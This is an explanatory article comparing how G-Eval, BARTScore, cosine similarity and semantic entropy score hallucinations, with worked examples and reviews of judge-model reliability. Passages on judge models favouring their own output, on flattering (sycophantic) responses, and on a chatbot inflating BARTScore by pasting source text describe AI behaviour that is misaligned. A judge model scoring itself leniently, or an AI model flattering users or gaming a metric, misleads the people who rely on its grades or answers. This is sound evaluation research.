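# How G-Eval, BARTScore, semantic entropy and cosine similarity score hallucinations in the same chatbot answers

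## What the four scores take in and what counts as a hallucination

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or that nothing in their source material supports. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. Checking answers by hand is slow, so evaluators often rely on automatic scores instead. Four of these scores rest on quite different measurements:

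- G-Eval has a second language model, the judge model, grade the answer against a written criterion. The result is a grader's verdict.
- BARTScore uses a smaller language model, BART, to compute how probable one text is given another. The result is a conditional probability.
- Cosine similarity compares two embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. The result reflects closeness of topic and wording.
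- Semantic entropy measures how far several answers to the same question differ in meaning. The result is an estimate of the model's uncertainty about that question.

The scores measure different things, so an answer can pass one and fail another. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tests whether language models recognise individual researchers. A judge model accepted 84,518 responses as showing real recognition and rejected 43,831 others in which the tested model had answered anyway. Cosine similarity to the reference text averaged 0.88 for the accepted responses and 0.80 for the rejected ones. The two groups overlapped so heavily that no cut-off could separate them, because an invented biography set in the right subfield still resembles the real one.

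No published study appears to run all four scores on one set of answers, so any comparison has to draw on studies that each cover some of them. This makes definitions especially important, because two studies that report hallucinations can be counting different things.

### Hallucination, faithfulness and factual correctness

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) that machine-translation researchers first used the word for translations unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage in a summary that the source document did not support, even a true one. Once chatbots began answering questions without a source document, people also used it for false statements about the world.

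The same answer can be a hallucination in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for his address replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real one. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage. Someone who studies open questions might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose making the standard explicit by having the evaluator choose a reference world (a document, a database, or established facts) and a policy for conflicts between sources. The evaluator then marks each claim in the answer as true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is marked false. By this definition, the reply about Holmes is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but not if it is the real world.

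*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the term "hallucination" to output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data. It treats falsehood about the world as a separate problem, factuality. In one of its examples, a model with a knowledge cutoff of September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris had since hosted the 2024 Games. The answer is wrong but matches the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because having a model decline to answer when unsure reduces invention but adds no knowledge, whereas retrieved documents can supply the missing knowledge. It is hard to apply, however, because evaluators can rarely inspect the training data, and none of the four scores takes those data as input.

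The scores fit better with a broader definition, in which a hallucination is any content in a model's answer that is false or unsupported by the text it should be based on. This definition combines two standards, faithfulness and factual correctness. An answer is faithful if a given reference or source supports everything in it, and factually correct if it makes no false claims, whether or not the reference mentions them. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) shows how the standards differ with a news passage that misnames Taylor Swift's album *1989* as "1988". A summary that repeats the mistake is faithful to the passage even though it is false, and correcting the title would make the summary unfaithful.

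### Factual drift and mere variation

Factual drift is the gap between what an answer states and what the facts, or the text it should be based on, support. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) uses "drift" differently. It measures "baseline behavioural drift", the variation in a model's outputs when it is given the same prompt many times. At temperature 0, which should remove most randomness, the number of distinct outputs was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, it was about 99% for both.

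Nicholson compared wording and didn't check facts, so these figures don't measure factual drift. A model could phrase a correct date in thirty ways without any factual drift, or repeat a wrong date thirty times word for word. *Know When To Stop* (2024) uses "drift" in yet another sense, applying the term "semantic drift" to a text that begins with correct facts and continues with false ones. This involves factual drift, but the term describes where in the answer the errors occur.

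### Five answers about the Eiffel Tower

An example question for comparing the two standards is when the Eiffel Tower opened to the public. The reference answer, which a dataset supplies as correct, is "1889".

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turn the standards into rules for such cases. The faithfulness rule flags an answer if the reference fails to support any one of its claims. The factual-correctness rule flags an answer only if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a specific, checkable claim is false. Applied to five possible answers, the rules give these labels:

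| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A: "It opened in 1889" | not hallucinated | not hallucinated |
| B: "It opened in 1887" | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| C: "It opened in 1889, two years after building began" | hallucinated | not hallucinated |
| D: "It opened in 1889 and was designed by Haussmann" | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| E: "I am not sure" | not hallucinated | not hallucinated |

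The two rules disagree only on C. It fails the faithfulness rule because the reference, which is only "1889", does not mention that building began in 1887. It passes the other rule because that detail is true. D fails both because it includes a false detail, even though its date is correct. E is unhelpful, but it passes both because it makes no claim that could be unsupported or false.

Whether C counts as a hallucination also depends on how much text the evaluator supplies. If the evaluator supplied an encyclopaedia article that dates the start of building to 1887, C would be faithful as well as correct. If the bare reference counted as the whole reference world, the added detail would be unknown under Liu and colleagues' definition, and C would not be a hallucination. Cases like C are probably common when a dataset's references are a few words long and a chatbot replies in full sentences.

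### What each score needs

None of the four scores works from the answer alone. The table shows what else each one takes in.

| Score | The answer itself | Reference answer | Source | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | yes | not in its original form | yes, or other context such as a conversation | no |
| BARTScore | yes | yes, unless a source takes its place | yes, unless a reference answer takes its place | no |
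| Cosine similarity | usually | the usual partner text | possible | possible, compared with one another |
| Semantic entropy | only as one of the samples | no | no | yes |

In *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), the judge model receives a description of the task, a criterion, a list of evaluation steps, the context and the text to grade. The context in the paper's tests was a news article or a conversation. If a chatbot named Haussmann as the designer of the Eiffel Tower and no source was attached, a judge model would have to rely on what it learned in training to reject the answer.

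BARTScore scores an answer against a second text, and the choice of that text changes what the score measures. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (*BARTSCORE*, 2021) recommend measuring faithfulness by the probability of the answer given the source. When the second text is a reference answer, they compute the probability in either direction or average the two.

The term "cosine similarity" covers an even wider range of comparisons. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) compares the answer with the reference answer. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) includes cosine distance in a measure that compares the answer with the question. In the Eiffel Tower case, the question contains no date to check B against. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) compares sampled answers with one another and groups those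 whose similarity exceeds 0.75, as a step in computing semantic entropy. A single method can therefore use two of the four scores, and readers need to know which two texts were compared to interpret a reported similarity.

Semantic entropy uses neither a reference answer nor a source. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) randomly sample ten answers per question for their main tests. The implementation in *OpenHalDet* (2026) also requires the probability that the model assigned to each sample, although Farquhar and colleagues offer a variant that doesn't need it. The score applies to the question, so if the same model produced A on one draw and B on another, both answers would share one score.

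This limits what semantic entropy can find. It targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with an irrelevant detail such as the random seed. If a model had learned the wrong year and answered 1887 every time, its entropy would be low and B would not be flagged.

### Thresholds and measures of agreement

Most of these scores are continuous, so a threshold has to turn them into a yes-or-no label for hallucination. For example, a similarity score might give answer A 0.95, B 0.90, C 0.80, D 0.70 and E 0.20. A threshold of 0.75 flags D and E, which score below it. If only B and D are factually wrong, D is a hit, E is a false positive (a correct answer flagged) and B is a false negative (a hallucinated answer let through). Raising the threshold to 0.92 catches B but adds a second false positive, C.

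Published thresholds vary widely. *HIDE and Seek* counts an answer as correct if its cosine similarity to the reference exceeds 0.9 or, in a separate analysis, if ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, exceeds 0.5. Valjakka and colleagues list other studies that use thresholds of 0.5 for embedding similarity and 0.3 for ROUGE-L. An answer with a similarity of 0.7 could count as correct in one study and hallucinated in another, though the spread of scores also depends on the embedding model.

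AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a score ranks a random hallucinated answer as worse than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the imagined scores, B and D are hallucinated and A, C and E are correct if the test is factual correctness, which gives six pairs. The hallucinated answer has the lower score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.5. If E is left out, as it would be in a study that drops refusals, three of the four remaining pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. If the test is then changed to faithfulness, so that C also counts as hallucinated, the same scores give an AUROC of 1. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for a version based only on the probabilities of the wording, not its meaning.

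Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With the threshold at 0.75, the imagined score flags D and E, while the factual-correctness labels flag B and D. They agree on three of the five answers, or 60%. Each flags two of the five, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52%, and kappa is 0.17.

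The correction matters most when one label is rare. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two AI auditors checked whether rewritten complaints had changed a material fact. They agreed on 84.5% of the rewrites, but kappa was only 0.16 because both mostly answered "no change". From those two figures, chance agreement works out to about 82%. The two human annotators in Valjakka and colleagues agreed on 90.3% of 300 answers. Their kappa was much higher, at 0.808, because their labels were more evenly split and chance agreement was only about 50%.

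Rank correlation measures how closely two continuous scores agree on the order of the same answers, so it can compare scores on different scales, such as a grade from 1 to 5 and the logarithm of a probability. Suppose the similarity score ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a judge model ranks them A, C, D, B. Of the six pairs of answers, four are in the same order in both rankings and two are reversed. Kendall's tau, a common form of rank correlation, subtracts the number of reversed pairs from the number in the same order and divides by the total, which gives (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. Spearman's correlation, which uses the differences in rank, is 0.4 for the same lists.

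Neither version measures how far apart the answers are. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that human evaluators saw differences in fidelity between models, and that automatic similarity metrics compressed those differences by up to 28-fold. If this compression preserves the order, the rank correlation stays high, but the scores sit closer together and a workable threshold is much harder to set.

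## How G-Eval grades an answer with a judge model

In G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model grades an answer by filling in a form. This judge model writes its own evaluation steps, and a formula then turns its probabilities for the possible grades into one number.

### From criterion to score

The prompt begins with the task, which for news summaries is to rate one summary of an article on one metric. The criterion comes next, with a scale and a definition. The paper's main example is coherence, which is scored from 1 to 5 and defined in the prompt as "the collective quality of all sentences".

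Liu and colleagues then add the line "Evaluation Steps:" and let the model continue. For coherence, the model wrote three instructions: find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a grade from 1 to 5. They call these steps a chain of thought, a term that usually means a model's reasoning about a specific case. Here the model writes the steps from the task and criterion alone, before it receives any summary, so the same list can be used for a whole dataset.

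For each summary, the judge's input ends with a form that has a blank after the word "Coherence". The form asks for scores only, so the next thing the judge generates is the grade. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they compute a probability for every candidate token before the software picks one. G-Eval takes the probabilities of the permitted grades and adds up each grade times its probability:

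score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

Suppose a judge assigns the grades 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.20. The score is then 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.45 + 2.00 + 1.00 = 3.70. A judge that reported only its most likely grade would return 4.

Liu and colleagues weighted the grades for two reasons. On some tasks one grade dominates, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, so the scores barely vary. Judges also tend to return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which leaves many texts tied. If a second answer had probabilities of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.40, its most likely grade would also be 4, so plain grading would tie the two answers. Its weighted score of 4.20 would separate them.

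The score still measures only the criterion in the prompt. In the paper's example, an article reports that the footballer Andros Townsend came on with seven minutes left, but the summary names Paul Merson instead. The summary's score of 2.59 is for coherence, so it does not measure this factual error. The paper's prompt for hallucinations includes the source text and ends with a yes-or-no question about whether the summary contains a factual inconsistency. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the weighted sum is the probability of "yes".

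### Hidden probabilities and the ablations

The formula uses the judge's token probabilities. These were available for GPT-3.5 but not, at the time, for GPT-4, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each text 20 times at temperature 1 and used the frequency of each grade as its probability. If 20 grades matched the probabilities in the example above exactly, there would be one 1, two 2s, three 3s, ten 4s and four 5s, with an average of 3.70. In practice, the average varies between sets of 20, with a standard error of about 0.24 for that distribution, which is enough to hide small differences between answers.

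To see what each part contributes, the paper removed parts in turn and measured the Spearman correlation with human ratings on SummEval, a dataset of news summaries. The GPT-4 results were:

| Version | Average over four criteria | Consistency with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.514 | 0.507 |
| Without probability weighting | 0.502 | 0.501 |
| Without self-written steps | 0.500 | 0.493 |
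| Bare request for a grade from 1 to 5 | 0.479 | 0.421 |

For consistency, the criterion closest to hallucination, the written task and definition helped far more than the steps or the weighting. The weighting made a larger difference with GPT-3.5, raising the average from 0.346 to 0.401.

However, the weighting lowered GPT-4's average Kendall's tau from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties. Unweighted grades tie often, and a tied pair counts as neither in order nor reversed, so a coarse grader can avoid errors on pairs it fails to separate. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for weighting is still limited to fairly small gains in one dataset. On that dataset, the full method correlated more strongly with human ratings than BARTScore or BERTScore did.

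### What current software computes

DeepEval, an open-source package from the company Confident AI, popularised G-Eval. According to its documentation, DeepEval runs more than 10 million G-Eval metrics a day. Users can write any criterion in everyday language or supply the evaluation steps directly. They also choose which fields the judge receives, such as the question, the answer and a reference answer. The default judge is GPT-5.4. Scores range from 0 to 1, with a default pass mark of 0.5, but a strict mode returns only 0 or 1.

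The rescaling is not fully consistent. The same documentation describes a grade from 1 to 5, as in the paper, but has users define rubrics from 0 to 10. Confident AI's platform documentation describes whole-number rubric grades from 0 to 10, which the platform divides by 10. The documentation of Opik, an evaluation package from the company Comet, describes the same approach. A score of 3.70 on the paper's scale has no single equivalent between 0 and 1. Dividing by 5 gives 0.74, while stretching the range from 1–5 to 0–1 gives 0.675. The direction of the scale can also change. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Utils*, a PyPI package for monitoring AI applications, the G-Eval hallucination metric uses 0 for an answer with no hallucination, so lower is better.

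The default pass mark of 0.5 also fits poorly with DeepEval's sample rubric for correctness, because it splits the band for mostly correct answers. The rubric assigns 0 to 2 to factually incorrect answers, 3 to 6 to mostly correct ones, 7 to 9 to correct answers that lack minor details, and 10 to completely correct ones. An answer with the right date for the Eiffel Tower but the wrong designer could pass with a 5 or fail with a 4, although the rubric describes both grades as mostly correct.

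DeepEval computes the probability-weighted sum when the judge returns log probabilities, the logarithms of its token probabilities. However, it has had bugs in locating the ones that belong to the grade. The changelog of DeepEval (2026) lists an August fix for wrong weighted scores that could occur when the same number appeared in the judge's reasoning and in its final grade. A November fix handled grades that a model splits into several tokens, such as 10 written as "1" and "0". Another November fix stopped the package from reusing a cached score after a user had changed the rubric. The same answer, judge and criterion could therefore produce different scores in different versions of DeepEval.

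A bigger obstacle is that many newer judge models again don't return token probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users of the GPT-5 series quote the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". When they tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, the models returned the log probability of the token they had produced, but requests for two or more alternatives failed with a server error. The weighted sum needs those alternatives because they are the other grades. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives, while requests to GPT-5.4-mini still failed. According to the documentation of the testing tool Promptfoo, the tool strips out log-probability settings for the newer GPT-6 Astra because the model does not support them.

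Software packages handle judges without log probabilities differently. DeepEval added a check for missing log probabilities in April 2026 to prevent unexpected errors in its metrics. In July, its documentation began to warn against using GPT-5 models that lack log probabilities as G-Eval judges. Opik requests the top 20 log probabilities and warns that scores can vary between models that provide them and models that do not. The warning names the GPT-5 family, which includes Opik's default judge, GPT-5-nano. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the probability weighting as an optional step. If a judge does not provide log probabilities, its "G-Eval score" is an ordinary grade produced with a detailed prompt, unless the software samples the judge repeatedly, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4.

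### What the judge checks the answer against

The judge model may check the answer against a source, a reference answer, or only what it learned in training. All three setups are called G-Eval, but they test different things.

If the judge model is given a source, it can test whether the answer is faithful to it. In an example from Opik's documentation, the criterion forbids any information that is not in the supplied context, so an answer that adds a true but unsupported detail should score lower.

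With a reference answer, G-Eval can test something closer to factual correctness, which DeepEval's documentation describes as the most common use of G-Eval. In the documentation's suggested steps, the judge looks for contradictions with the reference, penalises missing detail heavily, and accepts vague language. If the reference for the Eiffel Tower question is "1889", the judge should catch the answer "1887". It is less likely to catch the error in the answer that names Haussmann as the designer, because the reference does not mention a designer. "I am not sure" would probably get a low grade for leaving out the date, although it is not a hallucination. An evaluator who wants to count only hallucinations would need to drop the instruction about missing detail.

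When a reference is supplied, the criterion or the steps must also instruct the judge to use it. According to DeepEval's documentation, fields that the steps don't mention give the judge irrelevant context and degrade the score.

Some judges receive neither kind of text. Opik's compliance-risk judge, for example, looks for statements that may be non-factual, but the sample input contains only a customer's question and the reply. Such a judge has little basis for checking claims about a recent event, a private document or an obscure person. If the judge and the chatbot learned the same mistake, the judge will probably miss it, and the risk seems greatest when both are the same model.

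### Variation from run to run

G-Eval scores can change between runs even when the answer stays the same. According to DeepEval's documentation, this usually happens because the judge writes new evaluation steps every time if the user supplies only a criterion. The remedy is to generate the steps once, inspect them and keep them fixed.

Sampling a grade also adds variation. Exact probability weighting avoids most of it by using the whole distribution instead of a single draw. In the worked example, a single grade drawn at random would have a standard deviation of about 1.05, compared with 0.24 for the average of 20 grades. When the probabilities are hidden and the judge grades only once, G-Eval scores are as unstable as those from any other judge model.

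Lowering the temperature makes a judge's verdicts more consistent, but they can still change between runs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judge models, summarises earlier repeat tests in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that going from temperature 1 to 0 cut the rate at which repeated verdicts flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini's verdict still flipped on 7 of 29 questions, and on one of them it flipped half the time. The paper suggests that the remaining variation comes from how providers run the models, for example rounding and processing requests in batches, and it recommends repeated votes and panels of several judges. According to the notes to the OpenTelemetry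 package on PyPI, GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1, so temperature 0 is not always an option.

A judge's grades for the same answer can vary a good deal without changing the order of clearly different answers. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The responses had three levels of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. As the temperature rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the average standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 to 0.59 to 1.01. The Spearman correlation between the mean score and the true level stayed at about 0.88. However, those levels were far apart and averaging five scores removes some of the noise, so it would be harder to rank two answers that differ by one wrong date.

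How consistently a judge model grades also depends on the task. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), 91–97% of structured questions received identical marks across five runs at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8. When DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 60 essays marks out of 20 in six runs at temperature 0, only about 10% of the marks were identical. Checking a short answer against a reference seems more like marking the structured questions, while grading a long reply for overall accuracy is closer to marking essays, so those grades would probably vary more.

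Judge models can be inconsistent for reasons other than random sampling. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable two Qwen3 judges were when they compared pairs of answers at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. The smaller judge's instability score stayed between 0.123 and 0.133 on the easier set and at about 0.38 on the harder one. For both judges, the difficulty of the comparison affected instability far more than the temperature did.

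*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, concluded that scoring an essay repeatedly makes the estimate more precise but cannot correct a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. Sampling temperature accounted for 38–100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge. Each judge's average severity hardly changed with temperature, and subtracting it reduced the judges' shortfall but did not eliminate it.

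Using a second judge model reveals disagreements that rerunning the first one does not. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested 15 expected orderings in head-to-head comparisons of models. Twelve held in every rerun of the main judge, but only eight held with every judge, and every judge contradicted two of the 15. The paper recommends rerunning the judge a few times, using judges from more than one model family, and reporting a margin of uncertainty. For hallucination labels, agreement between judges would still be weaker evidence than agreement with people who had checked the facts.

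### Sensitivity to wording and scale

Small changes in the instructions can also move a grade. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) kept the texts the same and changed only the rating scale's format, its range, or whether it included negative numbers. Across three tasks, five models and two styles of prompt, these changes shifted scores by about 0.10 on average after conversion to a common scale, and put roughly 20% of texts in a different category. A drop of that size would take a DeepEval score from 0.55 to 0.45, below the default pass mark. Prompts with a detailed rubric were no less sensitive than prompts without one. The paper recommends checking whether a study's main findings hold under at least one other scale.

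Some evidence favors a short scale. *PersistBench* (2026) compared rubrics of 5 to 10 points on 30 samples with three judges, and the judges agreed most on the 5-point version. The test was small and used criteria other than hallucination.

*JudgeSense* (2026) measured how judges respond when the same prompt is reworded. On a five-point coherence scale, most of the grades that changed moved by one point. Grouping grades of 4 and 5 into one category and all lower grades into another removed 58.6% of the effect. Coarser labels look steadier partly because a judge can become less confident in a "yes" without changing it. A pass mark for G-Eval scores similarly hides changes that stay on one side of it and exaggerates small changes that cross it.

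More elaborate remedies try to keep the wording from affecting the scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) converts a rubric into a fixed specification, then adjusts the distribution of the judge's scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this method's agreement measure stayed relatively stable when the researchers reversed the order of the criteria or paraphrased them, while the agreement of methods that used the raw rubric tended to shift more. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) learns how to combine several judges and tests the combination with simulated faults, such as judges that become too critical or avoid extreme grades. Those faults don't change the order of the scores, so the test provides little evidence about judges that rank answers wrongly.

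### Preference for model-written text

Liu and colleagues warned in the original paper that G-Eval may be biased toward text written by language models. They used G-Eval with GPT-4 to score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5, which people had also compared. GPT-3.5's summaries received higher average scores even when people preferred the human-written ones. The human judgments were unreliable, however, since the annotators' agreement was close to chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Liu and colleagues suggest that the bias may arise because a model applies the same criteria for quality when it writes and when it grades.

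That experiment concerned text by a related model. Later studies have found that self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, varies a great deal. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with the ratings other judges gave. The difference ranged from −38% to +90% on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts, and from −21% to +56% on the paper's own dataset, so some judges rated their own answers lower than other judges did. Earlier work reviewed in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that the bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text.

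*UDA* proposes an unsupervised correction for pairwise comparisons of answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce the bias through the style of the responses and the data used in the later stages of training. A simpler precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family than the chatbot. This may not remove the bias, because the result with GPT-3.5's summaries could also reflect a general preference for model-written text.

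In a hallucination check, the answers usually all come from models. If the judge raised all the scores equally, the ranking would stay the same, but more hallucinated answers would reach a fixed pass mark. If the evaluator compares several chatbots and the judge raises one chatbot's scores more than the others', the ranking can change too.

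## How BARTScore scores an answer by its probability

BARTScore treats evaluation as a text-generation problem, whereas G-Eval relies on a judge model's verdict. Yuan and colleagues assume that a better answer is easier to generate from its source or reference answer. They measure how easy it is to generate with BART, a sequence-to-sequence model, which takes in a whole text and generates another from it token by token, as a translation system does.

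BART generates nothing during scoring, because the evaluator supplies both texts, x and y. BART takes in x. The software then steps through y and records the probability that BART gives to each token, based on x and on the part of y that comes before it. The score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities:

BARTScore(x → y) = (1/m) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x)]

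Here m is the number of tokens in y, and log is the natural logarithm. The paper's general formula allows a different weight for each token. Yuan and colleagues tried ignoring common function words and giving rare words more weight, but neither worked better than equal weights. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better. The calculation involves no sampling, so the same two texts should get the same score every time.

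### The four directions

The choice of x and y determines which errors can lower the score. Yuan and colleagues name four versions:

| Version | Text BART takes in | Text it scores | What lowers the score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | source | answer | content that is improbable given the source | omissions |
| Precision | reference answer | answer | content that is improbable given the reference, including true additions | omissions |
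| Recall | answer | reference answer | missing or contradicted content | invented additions |
| F score | average of precision and recall | average of precision and recall | any of the errors that affect precision or recall | an error in one direction that a good score in the other offsets |

Suppose the reference for the Eiffel Tower question is "The tower opened in 1889". An answer that gives this date but wrongly names Haussmann as the designer should score well on recall, because the reference is easy to generate from the answer. It should score lower on precision, because nothing in the reference makes Haussmann's name probable. An answer that instead added the true detail that construction began in 1887 would lose precision for the same reason. BARTScore would need a source that covers the tower's construction to distinguish the two answers. "I am not sure" should score poorly on recall,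 although it contains no false claim.

Averaging precision and recall can also hide invented content. An answer with a precision of −2.0 and a recall of −0.2 has an F score of −1.1, the same as an answer that scores −1.1 on both.

Yuan and colleagues use the faithfulness version in their factuality tests. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026), a method for correcting false claims, instead uses the probability of the evidence given the corrected claim. This rewards a correction that contains the evidence, but it does not score the tokens of any invented detail in the correction.

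### Fine-tuning and prompts

Yuan and colleagues tested BART as pretrained, after fine-tuning on news summaries from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, and after further fine-tuning on ParaBank2, a collection of paraphrases. The paraphrase step used 30,000 examples and took less than an hour on two graphics cards.

Fine-tuning changes the probabilities that BART assigns to texts. The version fine-tuned on summaries gives higher probabilities to text that condenses a longer document, so it suits comparing an answer with a source. The version fine-tuned on paraphrases is better suited to comparing an answer with a reference that should mean the same thing.

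Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) scored the same human-written news summaries with both versions in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. The summaries' average score, given the articles, was −1.376 with the summary version and −2.109 with the paraphrase version.

A prompt can also change the score. In BARTScore, a prompt is a short phrase, such as "in short" or "that is to say", that the evaluator adds to the input or places before the text to be scored. Yuan and colleagues collected 70 phrases for scoring against a source and 34 for scoring against a reference, and on most tasks they averaged the scores across all of them. Almost every phrase brought the scores closer to human judgments of whether two texts covered the same content. Only a few helped with factual correctness, so prompts are of little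 use for detecting hallucinations.

### How length dilutes an error

Suppose an answer has four tokens, the third of which is a year, and BART gives them the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The logarithms are −0.105, −0.223, −0.511 and −0.105, and their average is −0.24. If a wrong year with a probability of 0.05 replaces the right one, its logarithm is −2.996 and the average falls to −0.86. Now put the same improbable year in an answer with nineteen other tokens, each with a probability of 0.9:

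| Answer | Sum of the logarithms | BARTScore | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, right year | −0.94 | −0.24 | 0.6 |
| Short, wrong year | −3.43 | −0.86 | 0.05 |
| Long, wrong year | −5.00 | −0.25 | 0.05 |

The long wrong answer scores almost the same as the short right one, so a threshold separating them would have to fall in a gap of about 0.014. This is a serious weakness when scoring chatbot answers, which often surround one checkable fact with several fluent sentences.

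Errors that follow from an earlier error may also lower the score only slightly. BART assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, so once the answer contains the wrong year, a later statement that agrees with that year can be quite probable.

Summing the log probabilities instead of averaging them removes the dilution but penalises longer answers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out that the sum often favours the shortest answer, because every extra token adds a negative number. A correct answer of 40 tokens, each with probability 0.9, would sum to −4.21, lower than the short wrong answer's −3.43.

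Another option is to score an answer by its least probable token alone. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), a study of hallucination detection, applies this measure to each sentence, using the chatbot's own token probabilities. In the example, this measure would give both wrong answers the same poor score, whatever their length. It would also penalise a correct answer that contained one rare name.

### Why probable text can be false

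A token's probability depends on more than factual accuracy. A rare surname or an unusual word order can be improbable even when it is correct, and a common misconception can be probable if the source doesn't address it. True additions lose points whenever the second text is too short to mention them. Valjakka and colleagues describe this mismatch between faithfulness and factual correctness.

In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) measured how well probability separates true statements from false ones when there is no source. They tested 24 language models with up to 14 billion parameters on 48,680 short statements in eight languages. The average log probability of a statement had an AUROC of 0.725 in English, 0.550 in Hindi and 0.644 across all eight languages.

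To correct for this, they compute the log probability of each statement twice, once after a prompt describing factual statements and once after a prompt describing non-factual ones, and subtract the second from the first. Word frequency and phrasing probably affect both values similarly, so subtracting should cancel much of their influence. The difference had an AUROC of 0.778 in English and 0.689 overall. These results suggest that probability alone is weak evidence of truth and that even the corrected score makes many mistakes, though the tests did not use BART.

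A similar subtraction can show how much the source raises an answer's probability. The evaluator computes the answer's log probability with the source and subtracts its log probability without the source. Lai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffScore*, tried this with BARTScore on altered news summaries. Fluent but irrelevant summaries scored −4.23 with the article and −3.97 without it, so the article had not made them more probable. Clumsy but relevant summaries scored −3.01 with the article and −5.28 without it, a gain of 2.27. A rare name that appears in the source should also benefit from this correction, because it is improbable without the source and much more probable with it. An earlier correction, *HaRiM+* (2022), subtracts a term for hallucination risk from the average log probability.

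BARTScore gives copied text high scores. When He and colleagues replaced each summary with a copy of the whole article, the summary version's average score rose from −1.376 to −0.368, which means the geometric mean of the token probabilities rose from about 25% to 69%. A copy is faithful to its source, so its high score is not an error if the aim is only to find unsupported content. But a chatbot could also score well by pasting a passage that doesn't answer the question, and a near-copy with one altered number would probably keep most of the increase. Yuan and colleagues also found that BARTScore was worse at ranking summarisers that extract sentences from the article than at ranking those that write their own.

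Repetition can raise the score too. In He and colleagues' tests, adding 30 copies of each summary's last four tokens raised the average score from −1.376 to −1.091, even though it made the summaries worse.

The scoring model also tends to favour text from related models. He and colleagues used BART and T5, another sequence-to-sequence model, to score summaries that the two models had written. Each model scored its own summaries higher. BART-large gave its own −0.278 and those of T5-base −0.389, while T5-base gave its own −0.226 and those of BART-large −0.344. The researchers advise against using the same pretrained model to write and to score. Few current chatbots are likely to be based on BART, so the risk is greater when an evaluator replaces BART with a newer model from the chatbot's own family.

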